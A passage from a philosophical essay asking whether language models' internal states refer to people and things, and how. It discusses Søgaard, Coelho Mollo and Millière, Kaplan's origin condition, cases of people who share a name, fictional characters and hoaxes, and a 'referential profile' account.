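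The example is slightly unfair to a theory based on selection. The feedback never changed anything in B, so a defender could say that it selected nothing and B gained nothing from it. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a case that avoids this problem, in which one model goes through both stages of training and another happens to reach the same parameters through pretraining alone. They accept that some states in the first model would refer while the identical states in the second would not. They also imagine a model whose random starting parameters happen to match those of a trained model. None of its states would refer at first, though even brief further training could begin to change this.

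These results are less strange if we ask only about reference. The vectors for "My brother feels faint" are also the same in two conversations about different men. Most of the absurdity in Søgaard's example comes from the word "understands". If understanding is reliable competence, A and B must understand equally well, because they would always respond the same way. Coelho Mollo and Millière make no claim about understanding. So the copies are a good objection to making causal history a condition of understanding, but a weak objection to making it a condition of reference.

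They do show that we can't infer a model's history from its parameters. No probe or swap could distinguish A from B, so we would need records of how the developers made them to tell which was which.

The view that Søgaard attacks is the last of the five standard positions he finds in the literature:

1. John Searle, Bender and Koller, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that language models have only syntax.
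2. William Rapaport, Piantadosi and Hill, and Baggio and Murphy hold that they have inferential but not referential semantics.
3. Ellie Pavlick, Holger Lyre and Søgaard himself in earlier work hold that they have both kinds, and that the referential kind comes from a structure similar to the world's.
4. Cappelen and Dever, Mandelkern and Linzen, Lederman and Mahowald and Koch hold that they have both kinds, and that the referential kind comes from chains of communication.
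5. Patrick Butlin and, in a 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only chatbots trained on human feedback have referential semantics.

These groupings are approximate. Mandelkern and Linzen count Pavlick's account among those closest to their own, which would put it in the fourth group. Søgaard notes that Lederman and Mahowald may not take a view on whether models understand anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière have since added their argument about pretraining, so they no longer fit well in the fifth group.

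Søgaard defends a sixth position, that plain language models and chatbots both have referential semantics, which comes from structure as well as history. He suggests that structure is the more natural explanation for colour words, and chains of communication for proper names. This division is sensible because red and orange have distinctive places among the colours, but structure can't determine which of two identical twins a name belongs to.

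### Whom a state is of

Kaplan's condition on origin applies to one name in one person's mind, so it suits the question about internal states better than the history of a public word does. Extending it to models goes beyond what Kaplan wrote, but a state would then be of a person if that person had the right part in how the model came to compute it. But almost all the training text affects almost every parameter a little, so it isn't obvious who corresponds to the sitter for a portrait.

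Suppose two people are called Maria Keller, a chemist in Graz and a cyclist in Oslo, and the training text contains 900 articles about the chemist and 100 about the cyclist. If the name has only one source, that source must be the chemist. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a similar case against Cappelen and Dever, in which a famous boxer is the main source of a model's vector for "Muhammad". The name would then refer to the boxer even when the model tells another Muhammad his credit score.

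This objection again depends on the model having one vector for each name. After "the cyclist Maria Keller", later layers can compute a state that depends mostly on the 100 articles about the cyclist. To test this, researchers could retrain the model without the articles about one woman, then without those about the other, keeping everything else the same. Suppose the full model gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.80 as the cyclist's home, and this falls to 0.78 without the articles about the chemist but to 0.05 without those about the cyclist. The state's information about the cyclist's home would then come from the cyclist, even though nine-tenths of the articles are about the chemist.

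Retraining a large model without a particular document is very expensive, but researchers can estimate how much leaving it out would change a prediction. These estimates are only approximate for large networks, and they usually concern the model's output. To trace an internal state to a document, researchers would have to measure how the vector for "Keller" changes without that document and then check with a swap that the changed part affects the answer.

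The model might also merge the two women and write that a chemist from Graz won a bicycle race in Oslo. Kaplan's treatment of Ralph, who mixed up Ortcutt and Wyman, suggests looking for parts of the state that come from only one person. If one part traces back to the chemist and another to the cyclist, and both are detailed enough, the state represents two people whom the model treats as one. Under the principle of the dominant source, the state would instead be about the chemist and contain some false information. Kaplan's answer is better here because it explains why the race in Oslo appears in the model's answers.

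A fictional person raises the opposite problem, because the state may contain plenty of information without being about anyone. A model can give Robinson Crusoe's birthplace, describe his island and name his companion, but the causal chain behind the state ends with Daniel Defoe, who invented him. Defoe may have had in mind Alexander Selkirk, a sailor who spent more than four years alone on an island, but that doesn't make the state about Selkirk. Similarly, an actor can model for a painting of Zeus without the painting becoming a portrait of the actor.

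Coelho Mollo and Millière's account leads to a similar result. Raters may well reward correct answers about Crusoe, but the novel determines which answers are correct. The state could therefore have the function of carrying information about the novel, but not about a man who never lived. It might still be about Crusoe in the way a child's thought is about Father Christmas.

A model can usually identify Crusoe as fictional, so a probe might find a difference between its states for him and for Selkirk. It would find no such difference between a real person and a successful hoax. Suppose researchers added 900 articles about a third Maria Keller, a pianist who never existed, in the same style and detail as those about the chemist. The model should learn to answer questions about both women equally well. If probes and swaps also gave the same results for both, they would be detecting what the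 model had learned from the articles, regardless of whether the person existed. Only the records of how people came to write the articles would show that the causal chain behind one set leads back to a woman in Graz and the chain behind the other to an invention.

### Referential profiles

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* accepts the externalist account of how names pass from text to models, but calls it incomplete. A causal chain may connect "Paris" with a city, but it doesn't explain how a model brings up the right facts when the text is about Paris, Texas. The paper proposes that reference depends on a "referential profile", which includes the descriptions, inferences, memories, feelings and habits of correction that people associate with an expression. Models lack human memories and feelings, but these profiles leave traces in language, which training turns into numerical relations that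 models can use. On this view, any reference that models achieve is derived from human practice.

The paper is right that the causal chain leading to a word explains little about what a model does with the word. A profile could explain how a model distinguishes the chemist from the cyclist, and why it recovers so much about each from a name and a little context. In this respect, the profile is like a vivid name in Kaplan's sense that is spread over many numbers and activated by the surrounding text.

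But a profile doesn't determine who a state is about. Luke's profile of Peano contains almost nothing except a claim that is true of Gödel, yet he refers to Peano. Crusoe has a rich profile but never existed, and the invented pianist's profile could be as good as the chemist's. The paper argues that because we can't inspect other people's thoughts, we judge whether they refer by how they use words, draw distinctions and accept corrections. That describes well how we judge reference, but it doesn't follow that reference consists in these abilities. A model could pass every such test about the pianist even though there is nobody for its state to refer to.
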